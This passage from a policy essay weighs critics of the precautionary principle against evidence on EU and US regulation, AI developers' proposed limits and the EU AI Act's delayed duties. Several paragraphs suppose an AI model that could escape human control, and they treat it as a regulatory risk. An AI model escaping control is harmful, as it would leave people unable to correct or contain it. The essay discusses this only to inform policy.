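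The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which had already reported the four cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the article's criteria could classify a risk as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the criteria treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach a different count.

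The review's standard of proof also gives some support to the critics' first premise. According to the review, the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If reassuring evidence is almost never conclusive, very few alarms can be proven false, and a regulator who waited for conclusive evidence would almost never lift a restriction. The review is therefore good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of proven false alarms, but it provides little evidence of how many unproven ones there are.

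### Is Europe more precautionary at all?

People who make this charge often contrast a fearful Europe with an optimistic America. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested this contrast in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks from earlier studies, drew 100 at random, and judged which side had the stricter rules for each year from 1970 to 2004. A risk scored +1 for a year in which Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie. The average was −0.02, or 0.04 when they gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

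After about 1990 the balance moved slightly towards Europe, by the equivalent of three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. But the clearest differences between types of risk were in alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, and in recreation, where American rules were stricter. Hammitt and colleagues criticise earlier writers for drawing broad conclusions from a single area such as GM food.

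Hammitt and colleagues' method is limited because they scored the rules as written, not as enforced, and gave trivial and grave risks equal weight. They also recorded a tie for the 12 risks on which they found no information, which pulls the average towards zero. An essay in The Regulatory Review argues instead that European rules have tended to be stricter than American ones since about 1990. Both could be right, because Europe may have become much stricter on a few prominent risks while the average hardly moved. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a later book, whose editors include Hammitt and Wiener, that describes Europe and the United States as each applying precaution selectively, to different risks.

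The scores predate most of the EU digital laws that Draghi complained about, so they cannot show whether Europe is too cautious about AI. But they are evidence against the idea that a general fear of risk explains Europe's weak technology sector.

### Measures that end

Two of the Commission's five standards for precautionary measures, proportionality and review, address this objection in principle. A proportionate measure need not be a ban, and officials can lift a measure when they review it, but precautionary measures have no fixed expiry date.

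The EU has lifted some temporary bans and kept others. It let British beef exports resume under strict conditions in 1999, three years after the "mad cow" ban, and lifted the remaining special restrictions in 2006. The Council never lifted its interim ban on virginiamycin, and from 2006 the EU banned all antibiotics used to make animals grow faster. That was probably right, given the evidence on antibiotic resistance. A temporary measure can become permanent because the suspicion behind it was correct, so its duration alone does not show that officials made a mistake.

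An authority can make a measure easier to end by stating at the outset what evidence would justify ending it, and by letting it expire unless officials give reasons for renewing it. Hansen and Tickner similarly want regulators to plan for re-evaluation from the start. However, a company that holds the important data could withhold it until the measure expires. The authority could solve this by starting the expiry period only once the company has handed over the data.

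Regulators can also relax rules in stages. ITIF praises California, which in 2014 required a driver behind the wheel of every driverless car being tested and in 2018 dropped the requirement as the technology improved. The Commission's guidelines recommend this kind of limited measure, which officials loosen as they learn, but Castro and McLaughlin present it as sensible regulation, in contrast to precaution.

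Releasing a product to a few users before many works well for cars, because a fault in ten cars injures few people. It works less well for an AI model that could escape control, since a single copy might be enough to cause widespread harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall every copy. The release stages for a model that could escape control would have to limit what it can do or who can reach it.

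### Developers who ask for limits

By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves asking for limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let governments block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

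On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

These proposals are precautionary, and their supporters plainly do not oppose technology, but the proposals could still be wrong. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests, such as required tests that large companies can afford and new rivals cannot. The suspicion is reasonable, but it should be assessed provision by provision. Compulsory tests for every developer could protect the leading companies, while a waiting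 period that applies only to the strongest models would mostly slow those companies down.

Even a short delay gives up some benefits. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year through better diagnosis. Delaying all of that benefit by 90 days would lead to about 2,500 deaths that the model could have prevented. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of an accident that kills a million people by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Nobody knows whether it would. But a government that makes this comparison before it acts is no longer overlooking the benefits it gives up.

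### The EU's own delay

Meanwhile the EU was postponing some of its existing rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify its digital laws. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). This part delays important duties, eases requirements for some businesses and adds new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

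The EU has delayed its duties for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Delayed technical standards were another reason, besides competitiveness. The Act relies on these standards to specify how companies can comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. This supports a modest version of the critics' second premise, because a company can hardly prove that it meets a requirement if nobody has specified what counts as proof.

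*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) warns businesses that the amendment is not a broad pause in AI regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

### The charge in Cases A and B

The delay affects Case A more than Case B. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, so a tax office with a new fraud-scoring model may have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU has therefore postponed protection against the better-documented harm, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

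The objection has little force in Case A. The tax office can test the model on old files within months, and a requirement to do so would end once the test is complete. If the model fails, the office loses some of the money it would have recovered from fraud, but other checks could recover part of it.

ITIF would rather hold the users of an algorithm accountable for its results. Regulators would ask whether the algorithm injured anyone, whether the user had adequate controls, and whether the user corrected any harm. The Dutch tax authority would have failed all three tests, but regulators would have established this only after families had lost their homes. Castro and McLaughlin also want the police to assess facial recognition for bias before relying on it. If they asked the same of a benefits office, their position would differ very little from a mild version of the precautionary principle.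 They are also right that the office should not hold an algorithm to a higher standard than its own staff.

The critics' first two premises are strongest in Case B, because no existing test can show that people will keep control of the model. But ITIF's usual advice, to wait and fix specific problems if they occur, does not work for a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution where a mistake could be catastrophic, as with nuclear power. They thought the catastrophic danger from AI was imaginary, so they did not extend this exception to it. Their dispute with people who fear Case B is therefore mainly about the evidence. They dismissed Elon Musk's warning about the survival of civilisation as "nonsense", and quoted a robotics executive who compared the chance of someone building a hostile superintelligence to that of accidentally building the space station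 out of Lego. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not threaten civilisation, but it makes that degree of confidence hard to defend.

Whether the critics' third premise holds depends on how an authority writes the rule. A 90-day wait ends automatically, and a limit on access can end when a model passes a test the authority described in advance. A ban that lasts until developers prove that nobody could ever lose control of a model would probably never end.
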